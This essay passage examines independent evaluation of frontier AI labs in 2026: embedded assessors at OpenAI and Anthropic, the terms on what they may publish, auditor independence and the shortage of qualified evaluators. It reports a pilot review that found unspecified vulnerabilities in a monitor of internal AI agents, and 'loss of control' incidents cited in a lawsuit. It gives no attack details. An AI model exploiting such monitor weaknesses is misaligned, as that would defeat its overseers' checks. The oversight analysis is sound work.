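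Critics soon noticed that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the public radio reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who worry about a safeguard are unlikely to speak freely on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

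Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right to welcome the programme because the partners are credible and the questions worthwhile, and also right to argue that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Customers therefore won't learn from them how often ChatGPT's filters wrongly block or pass a reply.

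### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw and can't mention it gives the public false comfort. The terms for publication varied a lot during 2026:

| Review | What the company could hold back | What the reviewers could reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's automated R&D section, spring | Sensitive passages, or the whole review | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything (it hadn't) |
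| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Everything except a broad summary, and sensitive parts of that | Nothing about the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Only narrow categories fixed in advance | That they disagree with a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect their conclusions |

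The OpenAI review in the summer tested an actual validator, the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks, and that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The company says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

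That is a good use of access, but it doesn't give the public a good reason for confidence. Keeping the details of the vulnerabilities private is sensible, at least until they are fixed. But the evaluators could have tested the fixes and published the result without describing any attack, and saying that OpenAI had redacted something wouldn't have helped an attacker either.

The later terms are better. A Reuters story carried by NDTV says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information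 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Companies have a legitimate worry about leaks. An evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding the models' architecture. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

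These arguments support controlling how evaluators store evidence, but not letting a company veto their conclusions. A statement such as "the monitor missed 12% of our test cases" contains no trade secret.

A lawsuit can sometimes force a company to hand over documents that an invited evaluator can't get, but usually only after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and that the attorney general claimed the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

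### Who pays and who chooses

Auditors who want more work have a reason to please whoever hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, provides evidence of this from an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the ordinary system, in which plants had to hire their own pollution auditors, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

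For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment shows that who chooses and pays an auditor can greatly change the result. It can't show which change mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI safeguard.

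*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies, but it does need their permission to evaluate their models. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who depends on being invited back may soften a report even if nobody pays for it.

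The EU code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, whose conclusions the company doesn't control. An evaluator whose work would stop if one company withdrew access might not meet the operational requirement. Goodfire fits the definition less easily. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz also says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. That may make the models safer, but it doesn't give the public independent verification.

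Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

### Too few verifiers

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised another difference in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, but, he says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents. He gives no data, but the pilot at OpenAI makes his point plausible, because two people needed three weeks to test one monitoring system as it existed on a single date.

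The shortage of auditors also concentrates the work in a few organizations. METR now has people inside Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and in October and November published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, that flaw may go unnoticed in several companies' safeguards. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would achieve little if there were only two or three to choose from.

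Lawmakers can't fix the shortage of qualified auditors just by requiring audits. Under the EU code, companies should use external evaluators, but a company may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. This exception is realistic, but it weakens companies' incentive to help train evaluators. If Illinois audits begin in 2028 and too few people can do them properly, companies will probably buy cheap certificates that show only that the paperwork exists.

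The shortage is much less serious for rule-based validators. An ordinary software tester can examine the shop's refund rules in a few days using the specification, the code and the log, and two testers can check each other's work. Making more constraints deterministic therefore leaves scarce experts free to test the classifiers that need them. A public body could pay for a shared laboratory and let it choose which classifiers to test. One set of hidden cases and trained reviewers could then serve many companies.
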